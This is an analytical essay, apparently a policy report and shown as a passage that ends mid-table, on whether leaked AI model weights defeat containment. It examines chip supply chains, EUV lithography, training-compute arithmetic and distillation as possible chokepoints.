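# Physical chokepoints that remain for AI although trained models are cheap to copy

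## The argument from cheap copying and the premises it needs

A trained AI model is a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost. Many writers on AI policy conclude from this that governments cannot contain AI as they have contained nuclear weapons. Governments have slowed the spread of those weapons for decades, largely by controlling the uranium and plutonium used to make them. If these writers are right, a powerful model can be kept from a hostile state or a terrorist group only as long as the file is secure. Their conclusion depends on what a person can do with the file and how long the file stays useful.

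### What the file contains

The most capable AI models are neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of connected, simple processing units. The strength of each connection is a number. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, calls that number a weight. A model's "weights" are all the numbers it has learned, and a parameter is any one of them.

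Training sets these numbers. For a language model, the developer feeds in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make about four tokens, by a rule of thumb in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research institute RAND. The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of such predictions, the model can write, translate and program. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The developer then refines the model further, for instance by rewarding good answers. Training a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars in total, but the developer pays this only once.

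Inference means running the finished model, without changing its weights, to get an answer or an action. The chips must do new arithmetic for every token of the answer, so every use takes compute (computing power, measured in operations or in chips and hours). One answer takes far less compute than a training run. But there are a great many answers, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that most AI compute already went to inference.

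Copying the weights skips the training. A computer reads the numbers and writes them somewhere else, and the original owner still has them. Sastry and colleagues contrast the file, which any number of people can use at once, with a chip, which nobody else can use while one person is using its full capacity.

As with the chip, a state that has built one nuclear bomb and kept perfect drawings of it still lacks the material for a second. It needs more enriched uranium, which has to come from centrifuges, or more plutonium, which has to come from a plant that reprocesses spent reactor fuel.

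### The argument, step by step

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the argument most bluntly in its chapter *lock down the labs*. Aschenbrenner writes that a model is "just a large file of numbers on a server" and compares stealing it to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) are more careful in *AI and the A-bomb*. They accept that governments can control who gets the chips to build a cutting-edge model, but worry that very little can stop the model from spreading once its developer has released it. Reactors, centrifuges and scientists, by contrast, are fairly easy to notice when they cross a border. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes the same distinction between nuclear technology and technical knowledge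 that people can copy. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* applies the point to inspection, arguing that if a strong model runs on local hardware, without a connection to anyone's data center, outsiders can neither detect its misuse nor verify what its owner does with it.

Put together, the copying argument runs as follows.

1. Anyone can copy the weights, and nobody can recall them once they are out.
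2. Whoever has the weights has the capability.
3. The capability keeps its value.
4. Therefore controls fail once one copy escapes.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the Los Alamos comparison helps to show the problem. A copy of a finished bomb would include its plutonium, while a copy of a model's weights doesn't include chips, electricity or engineers. Treating the two as equivalent assumes that having the weights is the same as having the capability.

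The claim that nobody can recall the weights needs no such assumption, and the evidence for it is good. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models are usually not fully open source, because the developers keep the training data and code private. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) both stress that such a release is irreversible. Bengio and colleagues add that the websites hosting models can take a file down, which stops many casual users from finding it. A determined person can still get the file from someone who saved it.

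The developer's safety measures also do not reliably carry over to a copied model. A closed model runs on the developer's own servers, where staff can watch for misuse and cut off a user. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model, or retrain it a little, on harmful examples until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Fine-tuning typically takes much less skill and compute than training a model from scratch, according to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency.

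A thief need not publish stolen weights. Banerjee, in the short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks a state would probably keep them to itself, since the theft would harm its diplomatic relations if it became known. In that case one escaped copy means one new holder, and the controls still work against everyone else. That matters for judging real thefts, but for testing the copying argument it is better to assume the worst case, in which everyone has the file.

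### An invented leak

Suppose someone publishes the weights of a frontier model against the developer's will. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. This one has 3 trillion parameters, of which 200 billion are active for each token, and its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens.

The 50 trillion tokens amount to between 37 and 38 trillion words. The model has two parameter counts because, like many large models, it divides its parameters into groups and uses only some of the groups for any given token. It uses 200 billion parameters per token, about a fifteenth of the total, which reduces the computation needed. The next token may use different groups, however, so whoever runs the model has to keep all 3 trillion parameters available.

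A model with three trillion parameters takes up 6 terabytes if each parameter is stored in two bytes, a common format. That is consistent with RAND's description of frontier models as needing terabytes of storage. A one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many homes have, would download the file in about thirteen hours, so the argument's premise that copying is cheap is correct.

A leak like this is plausible. In 2024, a RAND study counted one permanent leak of a leading model, or two on a looser reading, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of outright theft as of December 2025. Still, Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relayed a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or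 below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that this is well below what is needed to keep out a state like China.

So the file is out. Who can use it tomorrow? Who can use it in a month, and who in two years?

### From holding the weights to having the capability

RAND makes the strongest case that a thief who has a model's weights has nearly everything needed to abuse it. Training takes data, compute and a great deal of expertise, and the weights are the product of all three. The thief otherwise needs only the model's architecture and compute for inference. The architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, is a much smaller piece of information than the weights, and the thief may be able to infer it from them. RAND put the cost of inference at less than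 half a cent per thousand tokens.

The half-cent figure is based on a price per token, which is what a user pays when somebody already has suitable chips and is willing to run the model on them. It doesn't settle whether a particular thief can get such chips, which is the point in dispute. The number of chips needed depends largely on what the thief wants to do. Sastry and colleagues estimated that a single copy of a frontier model of early 2024 might need only a few dozen chips, while serving thousands of users takes thousands. The buyer of a few dozen chips is a company or a well-funded group, while the buyer of thousands is the owner of a data center.

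The sources disagree about how much of an obstacle this is. *Unleashing AI for Peace* describes models such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek as easy to deploy on local hardware, and therefore useful to non-state groups seeking weapons of mass destruction. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) attributes the risk from the largest open-weight models mainly to well-resourced actors, partly because serving and fine-tuning them takes expertise. The invented leak, at 3 trillion parameters, looks much closer to the models the *Framework* describes. The worry about non-state groups is much weaker if "local hardware" means a room full of servers rather than a laptop.

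A model's performance is no longer fixed when training ends. Newer models can work through a problem before answering, and they often do better the longer they work. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that ten times more inference compute on a task can help as much as three to ten times more training compute, up to a point. Ord then considers a scenario in which training compute levels off at about the scale of GPT-5, OpenAI's model of 2025, and developers get further gains by spending 100 times more on each answer. The same chips could then run only a hundredth as many copies. Someone who stole the model would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay the full cost of running it, which by then would be the larger expense. The scenario is hypothetical, and developers may keep spending heavily on training, but it shows how two people with identical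 model files could have quite different capabilities if one had more computing power.

Ord also notes the exception of actors who do not want to run a model at scale, but want very good answers to a few questions, such as how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. Because they need so few answers, they can bear a high cost for each. Inference scaling also gives them more models to choose from, since a weaker model with more time to work may reach the level they need.

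Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. People who obtain a leaked model therefore need the rest of the system as well as chips, and they have to build it or find someone who has.

### Whether the capability keeps its value

A leaked model is a file and does not wear out, so in two years it will perform as well on the same questions as it does today. But the advantage it gives over people who do not have it, or who have something better, can shrink.

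Recent evidence suggests that advantage shrinks quickly. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. The gap has been even smaller in some dangerous fields. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that in OpenAI's August 2025 tests of hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model. In September 2026, Ahmed's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reported Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had weak safeguards and hacking abilities comparable to those of Anthropic's own Mythos models.

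Banerjee argues that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, stolen weights are worth little more commercially than what anyone can download for free. A thief also could not easily make money by selling access, because the original developer has more chips and can undercut the price. These points weaken the copying argument as a claim about rivalry between companies or states. They are much less reassuring about dangerous uses, because the leaked model loses its edge when everyone else gets the same ability. Instructions for making a pathogen are just as dangerous after a newer model comes out. Attacks on computer networks fall somewhere in between, because defenders can use the newer model to find and repair the weaknesses that the older one would exploit.

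Even *Situational Awareness* concedes that stealing GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, would not have helped China much without the methods behind it. Its concern is a later model that can do AI research by itself, which a thief could use to build successive new models. Banerjee likewise sees the most value in an unreleased model that speeds up research, with a hypothetical example that makes it five times faster. A lead of a few months would then become more durable, even if the stolen file itself was soon out of date.

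### What would settle the matter

The copying argument is overstated if two conditions hold. First, running a frontier model well must require something that most actors lack and others can withhold (a chokepoint). Second, the leaked model must fall behind newer models before the actors who lack that resource can get it. In the invented case, the leak would then mostly help organizations that already have data centers and engineers, many of which would have had a comparable model within the year. A small group with the file but no chips would gain little.

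The argument would hold if a few answers from a model running on modest hardware were enough to cause great harm, or if a model able to speed up AI research leaked to a state with the chips to use it.

Containment can also fail gradually, without a leak. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models actors who weigh the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. As hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, that cost falls, and more actors find the capability worth having. Controls can therefore weaken even if the policy stays the same. Sytsma argues that export controls and rules on renting chips provide a limited period, which governments should use to build defenses and guard the other inputs needed to turn an AI capability into a harm. On this view, the copying argument could be right that containment eventually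 fails, even if it is wrong that this happens immediately. How many years it would take is an open question.

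## What makes an input a chokepoint

A leaked model may be of little use to the people who obtain it if someone can deny them something else they need. An input is a chokepoint for a given actor over a given period if the actor cannot reach the capability without it, cannot make it or find a substitute in that time, and has to get it from someone who can refuse. The definition includes an actor and a period because being denied the same input may stop a small company for good but a large state for only a few years.

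### Cost and delay

An input is a chokepoint if the seller can refuse a buyer no matter how much the buyer offers or how long the buyer waits. A high price alone is not enough. The hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train a leading model keep most people out, but they don't stop anyone who has the money, including a hostile government. A long wait is not enough either. In early 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets had to wait months or years for large orders of AI chips. They could still expect to get the chips eventually.

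A buyer who is refused an input can often still get it by paying a smuggler a premium or spending years building a factory. The value of a chokepoint therefore depends on how large the premium is and how long the factory takes to build.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control compute more easily than the other things that go into AI, and they give four reasons.

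Compute is detectable in large quantities. Amazon's cloud business, for example, announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster draws more than 25 megawatts, even before networking, storage and cooling. A building that uses so much power needs permits and a large grid connection, and it will probably show up on satellite images. However, an owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and an outsider who finds one still does not know what its chips are computing. Smaller clusters are also harder to detect. At the same power per server, 32 chips, roughly the number that might run one copy of a large model, draw about 41 kilowatts, which nobody would notice in an office building.

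Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever has the chips can keep other people from using them. A hacker who breaks in can use the chips only until the owner notices and unplugs the network cable or cuts the power. A cloud company that rents out chips can cut off a customer at any time, but a manufacturer normally gives up this control when it sells a chip.

The third property is that the input can be quantified. An inspector can count chips and estimate how much computation they can do from their specifications (operations per second, memory capacity, and the speed of the links between them). There is no similar unit for the quality of a research team.

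Finally, a few companies dominate several steps of the supply chain, and new competitors can't easily enter. Sastry and colleagues call the supply inelastic, meaning that output grows slowly even when buyers offer much more money.

Excludability and concentration let someone deny others an input, while detectability and quantifiability help that party find out whether the denial is working. But an input can have all four properties without being necessary. If one company made all the world's blue server cabinets, the cabinets would score well on all four, but withholding them would stop nobody because cabinets of other colors work just as well. Sastry and colleagues argue separately that frontier models need compute, based on what developers have spent on it.

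### How the other inputs score

Sastry and colleagues also rated data, algorithms, skilled people and trained models. They did not rate electricity, so the last row applies their tests to it.

| Input | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (compute) | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
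| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Weights (trained model) | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Electricity | High in bulk | Medium | High | Low |

Weights spread easily, but their high score for concentration makes sense for a model that its developer still guards, because only a few organizations can train a frontier model and each can lock up its own file. After a leak, anyone with a copy can supply it, so one holder's refusal no longer keeps the model from others. Counting the copies would not help much either, because the same file can run on eight chips or eight thousand.

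Algorithms are also hard to restrict. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Developers can keep a new method secret for a while, and Sastry and colleagues expect them to do so more often. They note that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 disclosed far less than its paper on GPT-2. But this secrecy lasts only until an employee changes jobs or somebody else has the same idea. Data is slightly easier to withhold, since a hospital can refuse to share its records, but a published data set is as hard to recall as a published model.

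Skilled people are a partial chokepoint. A government can refuse a foreign researcher a visa, and researchers can refuse to work on a project, as Google employees did with Project Maven, a Pentagon contract from which the company then withdrew. But governments cannot ration people the way they ration goods, and Sastry and colleagues think civil liberties rightly prevent them from trying. Talent is also hard to measure well. Citation counts, for example, favor older researchers and vary by field. Skills do spread from person to person, but they take years to learn, while a computer can copy a trained model in seconds. A lack of skilled people may well stop a small group that nobody wants to join, but it is much less likely to stop a large state with its own universities.

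Electricity supply is too widely spread to be a chokepoint. Almost every country generates electricity, and a customer without a grid connection can buy generators, so no foreign supplier can deny a state the few megawatts it would need to run a model for its own use. A government does have real power over companies on its own territory, because a utility can meter a data center's consumption to the kilowatt-hour and can disconnect it. For a company that wants hundreds of megawatts in one place, electricity is a serious cost and often causes long delays.

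### Where an AI chip comes from

Chips score highly because of how companies make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips used in data centers. Sastry and colleagues put its 2023 share of the market for data-center graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, at more than 90%. Like a trained model, a chip design is a file that a thief could copy, but manufacturing the chip is harder than copying the design.

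Chip manufacturing begins with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A lithography machine uses light to print a circuit pattern repeatedly across the wafer's light-sensitive surface, and the factory builds up each chip from many such layers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Some analysts think chipmakers could produce high-end chips without them, but considerably less efficiently.

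ASML had the capacity to make only around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, according to its July results (ASML, 2026). It planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85 machines, and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Customers had already booked nearly all of the capacity through 2027 (Euronext, *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*). In October the company warned that its planned supply would still not meet demand in 2027 and 2028 (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up*, 2026). The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on customers' forecasts, which they can still revise (Nordqvist, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, 2026).

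ASML's 65 machines a year are few enough for an official to track each one in a spreadsheet, which makes them easier to control. Euronext lists TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron among the buyers. The last three make memory chips, so a refusal by ASML to sell would affect memory as well as processors.

The next step is fabrication, in which a factory (a "fab") turns wafers into working chips. Most AI companies leave this to a foundry, a manufacturer that makes chips to other companies' designs. The Taiwanese company TSMC had a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came next with 5.9%, followed by China's SMIC with 5.4%, as 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, reports from the same ranking. These shares include old and simple chips, and so probably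 understate TSMC's hold on AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90% of the foundry market for the more advanced generations, those labeled 10 nanometers and below, and Samsung had the rest. (The labels once gave the size of the smallest features on the chip, but now they are only names for generations.)

TSMC's 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer lines were still short of capacity late in the third quarter of 2026. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who say Nvidia and Apple took the largest share. TSMC is expanding as fast as it ever has. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that it has nearly 25 construction projects under way and plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, but that another 3-nanometer fab, announced in October, will not reach mass production until the first half of 2028. That is well over a year for a company that already has the engineers, the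 suppliers and a working process to copy, all of which a newcomer would have to develop first.

An AI chip also needs fast access to a great deal of data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides this with stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung took 50% and 33% of HBM revenue, and the American company Micron took 18%, according to estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The shares add up to 101%, presumably because of rounding. SK hynix's share had been 58% one quarter earlier. The investment bank Bernstein then estimated from export statistics that Samsung had overtaken SK hynix in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion to $7.6 billion, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026).

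Such quick changes suggest that large customers can switch between suppliers. No single memory maker is therefore a chokepoint, but the three together are one if they or their governments act jointly. Buyers are trying to secure supplies years ahead. Hsiao (2026) reports in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* that SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers. Its operating margin reached 80% in the third quarter, which gives some idea of what buyers will pay when they have few alternatives.

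Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks into a single unit. The leading method is TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which sets them side by side on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC owns CoWoS, so whether it is a chokepoint depends on whether customers could use another method, such as Intel's EMIB. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" when asked about EMIB in July. In October Wei said that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once, and that probably nobody else could, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. Outside assembly companies that work with TSMC are expanding too, so some of the know-how has already spread. Packaging looks easier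 to duplicate than either lithography or fabrication.

In the last step, assembly, a manufacturer mounts the packaged chips on circuit boards and fits these into servers with power supplies, cooling and network links. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron of Taiwan do this work, as do Dell and Supermicro of the United States. Assembly is not a chokepoint, because a customer turned away by one company can go to another, but it is a good place to count chips. The servers also need ordinary memory, which was scarce in 2026. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) reports that North American cloud companies ordered extra server memory even after negotiating multi-year supply contracts. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron accounted for 87% of sales of this type of memory (DRAM, which includes HBM) in the third quarter. TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to rise by another 15% to 20% in the fourth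 quarter.

These reports show that a refused customer would have trouble finding spare capacity elsewhere, but they do not prove that any step is a chokepoint, because a shortage by itself only adds cost and delay. They also suggest that suppliers currently lose little money by refusing a customer, because a supplier with a full order book can sell the same goods to the next company in line. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describes TSMC as increasingly open about the bargaining power this gives it. In a glut, suppliers would be much less willing to lose a customer, but ASML would still be the only seller of EUV machines.

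Companies seldom turn away paying customers unless a government makes them, as the US export rules on chips have done, so control depends more on the number of governments involved than on the number of companies. The Netherlands can stop EUV machines at the border, and Taiwan can stop most advanced processors. South Korea and the United States would have to act together to stop HBM. Far more states supply nuclear technology. Because a chip has to pass through every step, a refusal at any one of them is enough to stop new supply, but it doesn't affect the chips that customers already own.

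### If a rival could copy the input in ten years

Suppose that a state without access to ASML's EUV machines could build its own in ten years. ASML's machine is still a chokepoint for any purpose that matters only within those ten years. For example, refusing to sell it could stop the state from exploiting a stolen model commercially. Open-weight models are so close behind the frontier that the stolen model would lose its commercial edge long before the state's first machine worked. But the refusal would only delay a danger that does not fade, such as instructions for making a pathogen, by ten years.

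The ten-year figure is a guess, and Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list the time an actor would need to produce its own AI chips among the open research questions. EUV lithography took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, but later developers know that it works and can hire people who have worked on it. Withholding the machines may also speed up copying, since it gives the refused customer a strong reason to pay for a replacement. Sastry and colleagues count this kind of decoupling among the risks of controlling compute.

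A rival has to replicate every step that others withhold, so the slowest step determines when it can start production. Even a very rich newcomer still depends on established companies. Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk is building in Texas, has become a customer of ASML, and TSMC is discussing whether to use some of the factory's capacity, on condition that TSMC runs the operation. If Terafab succeeds, it will add another source of advanced chips, but ASML will still be the only company that makes the lithography machines needed to produce them.

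TSMC plans to adopt the next generation of EUV machines in 2030, so a rival that matched today's machine in 2036 would still be behind. That would be a handicap in a race to train the best model, but it would matter much less to someone who only wanted to run a model from 2026, because 2026-level chips would be good enough.

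## Training compute as a barrier to making a frontier model

Anyone who downloads the weights in the hypothetical leak gets the result of a training run without paying for it. But when newer models overtake the leaked one, the holder needs another leak or a new training run to catch up, and a frontier training run takes thousands of the chips that a few governments can withhold. The old weights help only a little. The holder can fine-tune them or train them for longer, but a larger model has a different set of weights and has to learn most of them from scratch.

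### The arithmetic of a training run

A simple rule gives a good estimate of the computation in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations for each parameter and token. To predict the next token, a chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. Only the active parameters count, because the others need no arithmetic.

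The invented model has 200 billion active parameters, and its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

An Nvidia H100 can in theory do almost 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision. In a large run, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so this estimate assumes that each one sustains 4 × 10^14. At that rate, 20,000 chips, as many as Amazon's cluster has, do 8 × 10^18 operations a second and would finish a run of 6 × 10^25 operations in about 87 days. The 32 chips in an office building would need almost 150 years.

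The run takes about 42 million chip-hours. In mid-October 2026, the rent of an H100 was $2.74 an hour according to an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At those prices the run costs between $114 million and $147 million. Someone who wants 20,000 linked chips for three months may well have to pay more per chip than someone who rents eight. The rent also can't be inferred from the price users pay per token, since the two moved in opposite directions in 2026 (Phillips, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, 2026).

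This cost covers only the final training run. Developers first run many smaller experiments to find out which methods work, and together these usually cost more than the final run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, considers them essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run.

The invented model also used little compute by current standards. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, also from 2025, is 1.5 × 10^26, which it labels speculative. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of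 mid-2026 took about 2.5 × 10^27 operations. The last row of the table shows this extrapolation, not an estimate for any particular model.

| Model | Operations | Time on 20,000 chips | Cost at $2.74 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 6 × 10^25 | 87 days | $114 million |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 7 months | $285 million |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 2 years | $950 million |
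| Largest run of mid-2026, if the trend held | 2.5 × 10^27 | 10 years | $4.8 billion |

Ten years is too long to wait, so a frontier developer needs several hundred thousand such chips, or fewer newer ones. But a fixed amount of compute soon stops being exceptional. In Epoch AI's data, the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 by the start of 2027.

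### How much of a model's performance comes from compute

High spending does not prove that developers need to spend so much. Perhaps a cleverer team could get the same result with far fewer chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked into this with data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, and worked out its training compute with the same rule of 6. Then they fitted this equation:

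log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, after a correction for guessing. The period term covers improvements in method that the whole field shares. The developer term, the "secret sauce" of the title, covers whatever lets one company get more out of the same compute than another. The remainder is specific to each model. All else equal, ten times more compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

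The equation can also express better methods as an equivalent increase in compute. With the same compute and developer, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Since a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, the shared improvements were worth about a 7.5-fold increase. But the compute used to train the best-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the older model's performance and 88% of the newer one's to compute. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

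The 5,000-fold figure is doubtful. OpenAI has not said how much compute GPT-4.5 took, and the study relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations, eight times Epoch AI's figure for the largest known run, Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 took no more than Grok 4 and the rest of the equation stayed the same, compute would account for a gain of about 2.2 in log-odds instead of 2.9. The total gain was 2.5, so compute would still be the main cause. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any estimates from the source of the GPT-4.5 figure, and compute was still the largest factor.

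Compute matters less away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explained only 32% of the variation in scores, and nearly half of the variation was unrelated to compute, period or developer. Two models from the same company could differ 40-fold in how efficiently they used compute. The compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold among the main developers in about two years, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. The 50-fold figure overstates the saving because it leaves out the compute used to train a larger model. Nvidia made the efficient model in that comparison, Minitron 4B, by cutting down the larger model and then training the result on the larger model's outputs. Even so, an actor who needs only an adequate model faces a much lower barrier than one who wants the best.

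The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because their makers do not disclose the compute this takes. With ten of them added, frontier progress depended somewhat less on training compute, though it remained the largest factor. The leading models of 2026 are all reasoning models, so the 80–90% figure applies to an earlier generation.

Compute alone is not enough, either. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer notes that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked methods the other companies had.

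### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with much smaller compute budgets can make up the difference by inventing better methods, replicating other companies' methods or distilling their models. An approach narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one, because if both become twice as efficient, the richer company keeps its tenfold advantage.

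Inventing new methods looks like the least promising option for a company short of compute. Testing a new method takes compute, often at large scale. Some inventions, such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, also help more in bigger training runs. Richer companies can pay more for talent too. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Given these advantages, Epoch AI thinks richer companies are, if anything, likely to invent faster, although a shortage of chips does push a company to economize and DeepSeek has produced some admired methods for doing so.

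Replicating an advance is easier than making it first, because the follower already knows it can be done. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team took seven months to build a rival that came fairly close (80.3 against 90.2 on one measure of accuracy). Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. However, even a company that learned a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Richer companies also copy poorer ones by reading their papers and hiring their staff. Followers still need to run experiments, too. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spent much more on compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

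Distilling helps the poorer company most, since the richer one has already paid for the stronger model. Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the gap between them severalfold but does not close it. It concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably cannot catch up completely, though it admits that the evidence is thin and that a big breakthrough could change this.

Although training compute matters a great deal, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, less than a year behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI argues that this lag has stayed roughly constant because the ratio of the leaders' compute to the followers' has not changed much. A rough calculation supports this. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, a company that always has a tenth of it reaches any given level of compute about 17 months after the leader. Methods also improve.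 The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues measured took a little over a year and a half, or three- to fourfold a year, so compute and methods together grew 15- to 20-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of the compute and the same methods would then be nine or ten months behind.

The calculation assumes that the follower adopts new methods immediately and puts the same share of its compute into its final run as the leader does, and neither is quite true. But it shows that a company with a tenth of the leader's compute can be less than a year behind, as long as the frontier moves this fast and the company can keep its own compute growing fivefold a year. A company whose compute grows more slowly will fall further behind every year.

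The gap between the United States and China could widen. American companies are building data centers with millions of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Frontier companies can also run more copies of their best models to speed up their research. However, Chinese companies smuggle and rent chips, and China may eventually make enough good chips itself. Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

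### Distillation

In distillation, developers have a strong "teacher" model answer questions or carry out tasks, and train a weaker "student" on the results. In the original, strict sense, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the finished text, but training on that works too.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that training on another model's answers appeals to companies short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it (Reuters investigation, in AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026). In one published case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples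 in two languages.

In early 2025, DeepSeek did this on a larger scale, with its reasoning model R1 as the teacher and several smaller models as students. Epoch AI reports these scores for the students based on Qwen2.5. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
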